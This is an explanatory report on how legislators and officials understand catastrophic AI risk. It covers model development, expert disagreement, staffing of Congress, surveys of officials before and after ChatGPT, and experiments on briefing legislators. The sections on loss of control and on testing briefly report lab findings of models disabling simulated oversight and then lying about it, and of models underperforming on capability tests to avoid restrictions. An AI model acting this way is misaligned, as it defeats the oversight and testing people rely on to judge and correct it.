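# How policymakers understand and act on catastrophic AI risk

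## What policymakers are asked to judge, and who informs them

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes death or disruption on the scale of a pandemic or worse. The harm could come from people who misuse AI systems, or from systems that act against human wishes and can no longer be corrected or stopped. Since the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, legislators and officials in many countries have had to decide how seriously to take this risk, and whether to regulate AI companies, test their products, slow them down or leave them alone. Few of these policymakers have technical training, and many of the people best able to inform them work for those companies.

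### How developers make a frontier model

The debate centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. An algorithm sets those strengths, whereas programmers write the instructions in conventional software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the development process in stages. Developers first collect a vast amount of text, images and other material. In pre-training, they have the network predict, for example, the next word in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they reward outputs that people prefer or that pass a computer's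 check, and penalise the rest. Many developers then connect the model to tools such as a web browser and a memory, which makes it an agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A developer who works this way chooses a reward that captures only part of what the developer wants. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a rule that fitted all of its training but was not the one the researchers intended. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made models better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but did not make the answers more correct.

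The developer also cannot read what a model has learned directly from its weights. The relevant patterns are spread across billions or trillions of them, and researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to a particular output. Engineers in older safety-critical industries must often show that a system meets a numerical standard of reliability, but according to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers cannot yet offer that kind of assurance that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

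### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse requires a person with harmful intent and a model that helps them. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, where criminal groups and attackers associated with states already use general-purpose AI, and more ambiguous for biological weapons. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The tests did not prove that the models would help, since a novice still needs materials, and nobody has measured well how much of an obstacle this remains. A company that publishes a model's weights also cannot recall them if the model later turns out to help novices make these weapons.

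Loss of control requires more to go wrong. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions: a system must be able to undermine human oversight, tend to use that ability, and be deployed where it has the opportunity, such as with access to cloud computing or a power grid. A malicious person could instruct a system to undermine oversight. The more common worry is misalignment, in which training leaves a model with goals that conflict with its developer's intentions, much as the agent in the coin experiment kept heading for the wrong place. In laboratory tests, models that researchers told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. The settings were contrived, and the models often failed in basic ways. Bengio and colleagues concluded, on evidence from before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the abilities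 needed for a real loss of control.

### Why the judgment is hard

A conclusion of that sort soon becomes outdated, because a test measures what an existing model does, while a law passed this year will apply mostly to models that nobody has built yet. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 scientists for the United Nations, cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over the two-year term of a US Congress, the slower rate would multiply that length by about eleven and the faster one by 64. This range is a large part of the problem, because a committee that plans for one end of it will be badly wrong if the other end comes true.

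Test results can also misrepresent the model being tested. Some models can distinguish a test from real use, and in certain experiments models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A reassuring result may therefore mean either that the model is safe or that the test failed to reveal what it can do. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests, but companies still design most of the safety tests for their own products. The United Nations panel found that government experts mainly receive the testing data that developers choose to share. Economists call such a gap in knowledge between a company and its overseers an information asymmetry.

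Both groups of scientists call the result an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench a useless or harmful rule in law, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may not get it until harm has occurred. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing booklet for policymakers, suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether they expect it to arrive while there is still time to act.

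### Why the experts disagree

Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome and others dismiss it, so policymakers cannot settle the matter by asking an expert. Field (2025) investigated the reasons for this disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe). He emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience, most of them authors at a leading academic conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety research.

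Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The division was not clean, however. In the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

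Field also asked how well respondents knew ideas from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Respondents who were more familiar with these ideas tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

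Field infers that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, which may be right, but his data support it only weakly. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Worried people may also read more about what worries them. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the study, and this small, well-read and very concerned group could account for part of the correlation. Field also gave respondents one of four short texts to read, three of which warned about technology, and their opinions barely changed. The response rate was about 10%, so the people who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't.

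The findings that survive these doubts are still useful to a politician. A distinguished machine-learning researcher may never have examined the argument a committee wants advice on, and the safety specialists in the survey knew somewhat less than their colleagues about the harder parts of ordinary machine learning.

### Many subjects, few staff, little time

The policymakers who must weigh all this usually have many other demands on their time. Members of the current US Congress had introduced more than 15,000 bills by June 2026, according to the website Legis1. State legislators introduced 1,346 bills on AI alone in the first half of the year, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Congress also has fewer staff who could help. The workforce of its support agencies is 39% below its earlier level, according to the R Street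 Institute's *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about Congress*.

*State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports a survey of senior congressional staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that helps congressional offices run better. In it, 81% of respondents said they felt overwhelmed by the demands of their jobs. Only 138 of more than 2,700 people replied. Unhappy staff may have been more likely to reply, but the most overwhelmed presumably didn't have time. Satisfaction with access to nonpartisan expertise had improved since 2022. The Benton Institute's *These frightening new survey results describe a Congress in crisis* reports an older survey by the same foundation, in which 6% of senior staff were very satisfied that members had the time and resources to understand policy.

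### Where the information comes from

Members of Congress turn first to their own staff. Personal staff cover many subjects, while committee staff, whom each party hires separately, can specialise. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains staffers in AI policy, told Transformer that aides come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. Fellowships such as TechCongress place technologists in members' offices, though some critics say these programmes too often have links to the technology industry.

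Congress also employs researchers who serve both parties. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and summarises bills, but it has fallen behind on the summaries. It tried using AI to catch up, but its director told a House committee in June 2026 that less than 3% of the AI summaries met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has a science and technology team.

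Hearings let members of Congress question witnesses on the public record, but the committee picks the witnesses, who are often the people with the most at stake. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett was already objecting that committees judged scientific programmes on the testimony of the scientists who had conceived them and would spend the money. Members also get information from government agencies, but they have long disliked depending on them because agencies answer to the president. Agencies may also not know enough, since the United Nations panel found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI.

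Company lobbyists have staff, money and knowledge that nobody else has. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in Washington in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. The Meta and Google figures cover lobbying on all subjects, not only AI. Legislators lose information if they refuse to meet these lobbyists, but if they meet nobody else they risk regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry instead of the public. Campaigners and think tanks also offer briefings and booklets. They usually have no product to sell, but they promote a cause that their donors share. The press can reach legislators without an appointment, but reporters need events to cover, and a gradual rise in AI capability seldom provides one.

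Chatbots are the newest source of information for policymakers. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers. The reporters found that the House had bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, about half of which were in use, and that one subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses and questions for a hearing. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives. In South Dakota, where state legislators have no full-time staff, Senator Amber Hulse uses AI for policy research, speeches and drafting bills. Some legislators are therefore studying the debate over AI with tools made by the companies it concerns. Staffers mentioned invented bills and clumsy prose, not slanted advice on AI policy, but slant would be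 harder to notice.

### The office that Congress closed

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give members early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, oversaw it. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies before Congress stopped its funding in 1995, during a wider effort to shrink government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* records that many people found the work balanced and authoritative, while critics called it slow, costly, sometimes biased and a duplicate of what other bodies did. Congress never repealed the law that established the office, so it could revive the office by funding it. The House tried to do this in 2019 with $6 million, but the final budget left the money out.

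The replacement came late and was smaller. The Government Accountability Office began technology assessments in 2002 and had completed 16 by 2019, when it set up its current science and technology team with 49 analysts. The team now has more than 100 staff. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing". The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. That is slightly less than the four companies above spent on lobbying in 2025. One supporter of a revival thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million.

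Whether it would have helped with AI is uncertain. The complaint about slowness would matter more for AI, where results go out of date within months. But Germany kept its equivalent office, and had a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched.

### Attention, concern, understanding and action

Policymakers' responses to AI risk involve four things that are easy to confuse: attention, concern, understanding and action. Attention is the time a politician gives the issue, for example by taking a meeting, asking a question or scheduling a hearing. Concern is how likely and how grave the politician thinks a catastrophe would be. Understanding means knowing how models work, what the evidence is and where experts differ, and someone can understand all this and still not be worried. Action means making changes to laws, budgets or rules.

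Any of these can occur without the others. The Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026 at which the talk turned to existential fears, but members also raised worries about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots and the use of people's likenesses in pornography. The members were paying attention to AI, but they had different concerns about it. A legislator may also vote for a safety bill out of party loyalty, or against one while privately alarmed, so votes are a poor measure of belief.

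Agenda-setting is the political science term for how some problems get policymakers' attention and others do not. Policymakers have little time, so a slowly growing risk competes with matters that have deadlines until an accident or a prominent warning makes it a higher priority. Framing means presenting an issue so that one aspect stands out, such as safety, jobs or competition with China. It affects what people think the problem is once they attend to it. The Federation of American Scientists illustrates this with AI-assisted cyberattacks. People who regard AI as mostly hype think the danger is overrated. Those who see AI as a powerful but normal technology expect defences to spread over the next couple of decades and keep the danger manageable. Those who expect superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, fear autonomous attacks beyond human control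 in the near future and want regulation that matches that threat.

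## Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of American local politicians, one conducted six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the other in spring 2023. Both surveys asked the same questions about what the politicians expected of AI, but the second used a new sample. The researchers knew of only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which dealt with whether local officials would accept uses such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery.

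CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials for academic research, randomly sampled people elected to govern counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It collected 524 complete responses in May and June 2022 and 504 a year later. About 57% of the respondents were Republicans or leaned that way, and the typical municipal official served a town of about 5,000 people. Local officials don't regulate AI developers, but state legislators sometimes copy their policies. Hatz and colleagues give the example of Seattle's AI guidelines, which influenced Washington state law. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker concerned with catastrophic risks, paid for the data collection.

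### What changed in a year

Officials rated how strongly they agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government" and said whether they expected AI's overall effect on the United States up to 2100 to be positive or negative. The answers to both questions changed substantially.

| Share of officials | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support government regulation of AI | 56% | 74% | +18 (12 to 24) |
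| Republicans who support it | 43% | 68% | +25 (17 to 33) |
| Democrats who support it | 75% | 84% | +9 (1 to 17) |
| Expect a negative effect to 2100 | 35% | 55% | +20 (14 to 26) |
| Expect a positive effect to 2100 | 37% | 22% | −15 (−20 to −10) |

The intervals treat each wave as a simple random sample. For overall support for regulation, the standard error of the difference is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 524 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 504), or 2.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.7 points around the 18-point rise, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 12 to 24 points. Sampling error therefore cannot explain the rise. But the calculation does not account for officials who never replied, and if different kinds of officials replied in the two years, the true change could lie outside that range.

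Republicans appear to have moved most, from minority support to a clear majority, although Democrats started at 75% and had less room to rise. The evidence that the parties moved by different amounts is weaker than the percentages suggest. Hatz and colleagues' regression, which scores answers from −2 to 2 and adjusts for the officials' age, sex, education and district, implies a rise of 0.37 among Democrats and about 0.66 among Republicans. After correcting for the many tests they ran, the researchers could not rule out that both parties had moved equally.

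The gloomier outlook to 2100 is harder to interpret, because how much of it shows up in particular subjects depends on how "don't know" answers are treated. The survey also covered 17 specific effects that AI might have between 2025 and 2050, from jobs to war. In the main analysis, which counted every "don't know" as neutral, none of the answers changed significantly. When the researchers instead treated the "don't know" answers as missing and estimated what those people would have said, five expectations had become significantly worse: those for jobs, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation.

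Before the question about 2100, the researchers asked a random half of the officials to think about children born in their community that day, some of whom might still be alive at the end of the century. This made no significant difference to the answers.

### Why the survey does not isolate ChatGPT's effect

ChatGPT's effect on officials' opinions can't be isolated because there was no comparison group that spent the year without it. Other events between the two survey waves may also have affected opinions. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, in March 2023, and that spring prominent researchers called for a pause in AI development and warned of human extinction. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022. The two samples contained different people, so it is impossible to tell which individuals changed their minds. Both surveys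 also used the same questions, so they didn't cover whether officials had used ChatGPT.

The same thing happened in Switzerland. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, 2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss residents in early 2022 and a similar number in the summer of 2023, asking whether AI use would be acceptable in seven kinds of decision. The share of answers that called it "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share that wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%. A purely American cause, such as a shift within the Republican Party, is therefore less likely to be the full explanation. But the Swiss study has the same design and weakness, and the share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI tripled over the period.

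First-hand use of AI probably did little to shape officials' views in 2023. According to Gallup figures in Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, only 17% of American public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in the second quarter of 2023, when the second wave of the officials' survey took place. Elected officials may have been more curious than employees, but most had presumably read or heard about chatbots more than they had used them.

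News coverage is the most obvious alternative explanation, though there is some evidence against it. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025) combined repeated surveys of Dutch adults with a computer analysis of news coverage of ChatGPT, and found that exposure to the news did not influence people's views of ChatGPT's effect on society. That finding may not apply to politicians, who follow the news as part of their job, and a warning from a famous scientist may influence them more than the volume of coverage does. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences.

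### The risks officials had in mind

In the two waves combined, a majority of officials expected AI to increase surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%) and political polarization (59%), to make data less secure (64%) and to weaken American democracy (53%). They were more hopeful about innovation, which 62% expected AI to speed up, and about transport and infrastructure.

Most of these harms are serious but not catastrophic. The closest to catastrophic was war between great powers, which 56% thought AI would make more likely. That question was also among those with the most "don't know" answers. Officials were not asked about engineered pandemics, loss of control or extinction, so the results cannot show how many worried about them. The results do show that a politician in 2023 could have plenty of reasons to want AI regulated without believing that it might kill large numbers of people.

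The policies that officials favoured fit this reading. Among those asked, 80% supported stricter data privacy rules, 76% supported retraining for workers who might lose their jobs, and 72% supported rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Each official saw only five of the 15 policies, so each figure is based on about a third of the sample. Democrats were keener than Republicans on most of the policies, although the two parties expected much the same effects from AI.

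In the two waves combined, 52% of officials disagreed that they were adequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% agreed. (The paper's results section gives the first figure as 54%.) 57% also thought their local government was unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years, which gave them little reason to study the subject.

### Policymakers as users of AI

By 2026 policymakers had first-hand experience of chatbots. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports a survey of 2,060 people in and around the federal government, conducted between February and April of that year by Penta Group, a consultancy that advises companies on policy. Six in ten respondents used AI at least once a day, most commonly for background research (42%) and for writing and editing (40%). Twenty-seven percent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and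 level with the shares for experts and web searches.

The "policymakers" sampled included senior staff and "key opinion formers" as well as officials, according to Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026). Such figures vary a great deal depending on who is surveyed. Agility PR's *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026), for example, puts daily use among Washington "policy insiders" at 96%.

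Penta's respondents also ranked the areas in greatest need of more federal regulation, and 51% put AI in their top three, compared with 34% for cryptocurrencies. Daily use and a wish for regulation can therefore coexist in the same group. But Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% compared with 57%) and less likely to avoid it entirely (5% compared with 13%), while Democratic politicians are more favourable to regulation. Using AI may make people relaxed about it, people who are already relaxed about it may use it more, or party may shape both.

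### Whether using a chatbot raises or lowers concern

There are two competing accounts of how first-hand experience with AI affects people's views of catastrophic risk. The first is that watching a machine do skilled work in seconds makes its power vivid, so people begin to take warnings about more capable successors seriously. The second is that regular use makes AI seem ordinary and catastrophe remote. In a variant of the second account, AI's errors have this effect, because someone who has seen a chatbot invent a legal case will find it hard to imagine one taking over the world.

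The best test is an experiment run in Britain in July 2023 and reported in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,041 working-age adults who had ChatGPT accounts, though most used them rarely or never. Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. They then asked everyone about AI, jobs and politics.

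Participants who had used ChatGPT were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want government to limit some forms of it. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to see benefits for themselves or in general. Participants were randomly assigned to use the chatbot, so the difference is an effect of using it and not of prior enthusiasm. This counts against the vividness account, at least for the question closest to catastrophic risk. The variant about errors also looks weak, since the great majority of users rated ChatGPT as useful and seem to have become less worried because it worked.

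The experiment also helps to interpret the survey of local officials, whose second wave had ended only weeks earlier. If using the chatbot affected American officials as it affected British workers, it would have lowered their support for regulation. Their support rose instead, probably because of something other than their own use of the chatbot.

The result has other limits. The session lasted about half an hour and participants answered the questions immediately afterward, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted. The participants were not politicians. The tasks were also modest compared with what models can do in 2026. For example, no participant watched an AI agent break into a computer network. *Does AI change what people expect from government*, the University of St.Gallen's summary of the research, similarly notes that people may come to feel their jobs are more at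 risk as AI gets more powerful and companies use it more widely.

The vividness account fits the evidence on jobs better. *Substance or Spectacle?*, a paper from the Phoenix Center, a Washington policy research group, uses Pew Research Center survey data in which nearly three in four workers worried about AI's effect on workers in general, but only about one in three also worried about themselves. Heavy AI users were markedly more likely than light users to add this personal worry, although they were no more worried about society. Haslberger and colleagues found no such rise in personal worry, but their ChatGPT group became more supportive of government retraining programmes, perhaps because they saw what AI might do to other people's jobs.

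More recent surveys cover more people but cannot separate cause from effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026. Among heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, 29% expected it to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 54% of people who had not used it at all. The two groups differed less on regulation, with 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users saying government had done too little to regulate AI.

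Heavy users were about as likely as non-users to expect harm to privacy (69% and 68%) and to jobs (57% and 58%), which suggests that familiarity with AI does not simply make people more comfortable with it. Annenberg did not ask about catastrophe, so its survey cannot show whether heavy users are less worried about it than non-users, as their general outlook might suggest, or equally worried, as they are about privacy.

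Part of the gap in outlook between users and non-users probably exists because people who view AI negatively are less likely to use it. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share of non-users with a negative outlook rose from 46% to 54%. If critics stopped using AI, both shares would rise even if no one changed their mind. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) gives the same caution about an August 2024 survey, in which users were more positive than non-users of the same age, education and politics.

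Comparisons between age groups can suggest the opposite, that people who use AI more dislike it more. *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals* (Sheera, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which young Americans used AI the most and were also the most likely to expect it to harm society. The survey result doesn't establish the headline's claim, because the young people who dislike AI may not be the ones who use it. In Annenberg's data, adults under 30 used AI more than those over 65 and were gloomier about it, but heavy users as a whole were less gloomy than non-users.

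Using AI may also weaken strong feelings about it, whether positive or negative. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-reported dependence on AI rose, while their negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17 on a five-point scale and their positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65. The sample was small and had no comparison group, so the change may be unrelated to use. Still, a politician who no longer thinks much about AI would pose a different problem for safety campaigners than one who has become an enthusiast.

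People can be both enthusiastic and worried about chatbots. In a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70% felt worried about the potential risks, so at least 47% felt both.

On balance, the evidence suggests that using a chatbot makes AI seem less threatening to humanity, but the only experiment that tested this directly is more than three years old. None of these studies tested politicians. Nor did any show some users a chatbot's mistakes and others its successes, which would be needed to properly test whether seeing errors makes AI seem less threatening.

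### Chatbots and children

Legislators could also regulate one kind of harm from chatbots without relying on forecasts. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October and later supported SB 243, a bill by California state senator Steve Padilla. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025.

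The law covers companion chatbots, which provide human-like conversation to meet a user's social needs. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

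Legislators had a victim, a company, a remedy within a state's power, and a parent who could explain the harm without technical knowledge. Catastrophic risk has none of these before a catastrophe happens. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, notes that the public favours strong regulation of AI but ranks the issue low among its concerns, which leaves policy to elites and institutions. A bereaved mother can lead people to give the issue higher priority, which a probability estimate seldom does.

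SB 243 does not require anyone to test whether a model could help make a weapon or escape its developer's control, so a legislator could vote for it without having considered either danger. Harm to children was not among the 17 effects in the survey of local officials, and researchers in 2022 had little reason to expect it from chatbots. In Annenberg's survey four years later, 61% of adults expected AI to make children less safe online, and a smaller share expected it to harm employment.

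## An experiment on 7,300 state legislative offices

The passage of SB 243 suggests that a story about one person can reach legislators whom a technical argument would not, but a single bill cannot establish this. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, two AI policy scholars at Purdue University ran an experiment on the question (Schiff and Schiff, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States. They preregistered the study, committing to a plan before they saw the results.

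### Six versions of one email

Every email invited the recipient to a webinar on AI for state legislators that December. One version also told a story, another gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each version had two framings, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics and social effects, for a total of six emails. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one story about the growing rivalry between the United States and China and another about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition.

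The researchers randomly assigned the emails to offices, so a difference in response too large to be due to chance must come from the emails. They measured engagement by recording whether anyone clicked through to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% relative to the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. The number of extra offices this represents depends on the control email's engagement rate. If that rate were 5%, expert information would engage 14 more offices per thousand and a story 17 more. If it were 10%, the gains would be 28 and 34. At either rate, more than 85% of offices would still not engage, whichever email they received.

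The small gap between stories and expert information is not evidence that stories work better. If we again assume that the control rate was 10% and that each kind of content went to a third of the offices, the gap would be 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points either way. Schiff and Schiff's conclusion that stories were just as effective is a fair summary, but the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for either one.

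Legislators of both parties also engaged as readily with the ethical framing as with the economic one. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), an observational study, suggests that framing does matter. It compared about five million Twitter messages on AI from the public with messages on AI from members of Congress. Public discussion tended to come before congressional attention, but only when it was about AI's economic side. Both results may be right, since an office can open an email about a wrongful arrest without the member ever mentioning the subject in public.

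### What a click measures

A click shows that someone briefly paid attention to the subject. That person may have been an aide, may have closed the page at once, or may have come away with a mistaken idea of what AI does. A legislator who thinks the warnings are nonsense might open a fact sheet to look for arguments against them. The experiment did not measure what recipients learned or how they later voted. The emails also contained different links, and a think tank's home page is less inviting than a story, so curiosity about the link may explain part of the gain.

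Engagement was higher in what political scientists call more professional legislatures, which have longer sessions, more staff and better resources. The offices with the least help are therefore the hardest to inform by email, since they may have nobody to read it. Engagement was also higher in states with less experience of AI policy, which suggests that basic information is most welcome before a legislature has dealt with a subject. Schiff and Schiff could not randomize either characteristic, so some other difference between states could explain both patterns. The second pattern may also have faded, since state legislators now introduce so many AI bills that few legislatures can still be new to the subject.

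The emails were about competition and ethics, not extinction or loss of control. Robert Williams's arrest really happened, whereas a story about AI escaping human control has to be hypothetical. Some legislators would find such a story gripping and others would dismiss it as science fiction. The experiment can't show which reaction is more common.

### When a story backfires

A story that gets read can still fail to persuade. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey experiment about childcare from autumn 2019. The researchers invited 7,387 state legislators, randomly assigned participants to four groups, and analysed 623 responses. One group read a 521-word argument for state subsidies and incentives. Another read a 671-word story that made the same case through Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who cannot find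 affordable care for their two children. A third read the argument and a shortened story, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers expected the story to win support.

| Outcome, on a seven-point scale | Effect of the story compared with no message | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the policies | −0.27 | 0.210 |
| Intention to advocate for them | −0.36 | 0.044 |
| Agreement with arguments for them | −0.30 | 0.063 |
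| Agreement with arguments against them | +0.42 | 0.022 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the story had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. By that standard, the story did not reduce support for the policies. But it made legislators less inclined to promote them, for instance by introducing them for debate, and more inclined to agree with objections such as that childcare programmes waste public money. It also weakened Republicans' belief in the arguments for the policies more than Democrats'. Yet the same story had increased support among the general public in a survey that season.

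These results are fragile. Only 8% of the invited legislators were included in the analysis, and women and Democrats were more likely to take part. The effect on advocacy barely reached statistical significance and was one of many comparisons.

Stories may have done better in the AI experiment than in the childcare one because the parties already disagreed about childcare subsidies, which Republicans rated almost three points lower than Democrats did. Legislators who had already taken a side could treat the story as an opponent's tactic. In 2021 AI was new to most legislators, and Schiff and Schiff asked only for their attention. AI regulation has since become more familiar without dividing the parties as deeply, at least among local officials surveyed in 2023, when majorities in both parties supported it. If catastrophic risk becomes a party issue, stories about it will probably get reactions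 more like those Winett and colleagues found for childcare.

Expert evidence may persuade politicians across party lines more easily. In a 2021 survey experiment, *Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, the political scientist Nathan Lee presented American local and state officials with established expert findings on disputed policies. The officials' beliefs and preferences moved toward the evidence, even when it challenged their party's usual position. But politicians risk nothing by changing their minds in a survey. Lee also chose subjects on which experts had reached a finding, whereas machine-learning researchers are divided over whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

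### Fifteen minutes with a legislator

In *Legislating while Learning*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer (2018) tested whether information changes what legislators do in office. He joined an American state legislature, which he does not name, as an intern for its bipartisan veterans' caucus. He prepared briefings on 16 bills, randomly assigned four to each of 76 legislators, and met nearly all the legislators in person for about 15 minutes each. For each bill, he handed over a one-page report on the problem, the cost and the proposed changes to the law, and he avoided saying which politicians or interest groups were in favour.

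Zelizer briefed each legislator on some bills and not others, then compared how often legislators cosponsored the two sets. Cosponsoring a bill means endorsing it publicly, which is a much greater commitment than a click. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the rest, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 9.6). That is roughly one additional cosponsorship for every 20 briefings.

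The legislators seem to have absorbed the content of the briefings, not just the names of the bills. One bill contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer criticized the bill in his briefing. Legislators he briefed were 16 points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it, even though the sponsor had corrected the error by the time of the vote. Zelizer singled out this one bill afterwards, so the exact figures mean little. But a briefing that only reminded legislators that the bill existed should not have lowered their support for it.

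However, the briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to cosponsor the same sponsor's other bills. They had little effect on the rest, so they widened the gap between likely supporters and likely opponents. If briefings on AI work the same way, they will more often move mildly concerned legislators to act than persuade sceptics.

Veterans' bills are also an easy case because they are popular, the parties seldom fight over them, and no veterans' group had a registered lobbyist in the legislature. In *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, a 2022 interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Zelizer said he would expect much smaller effects on prominent and contested issues, where legislators have already thought hard and their party is pressing them. He compared his results with experiments in which voters contacted their legislators about a bill. That contact raised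 the chance of a supportive vote by 10 to 15 points, about three times the effect of his briefings. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, likewise reports that state legislators' agendas respond to constituents and national politicians.

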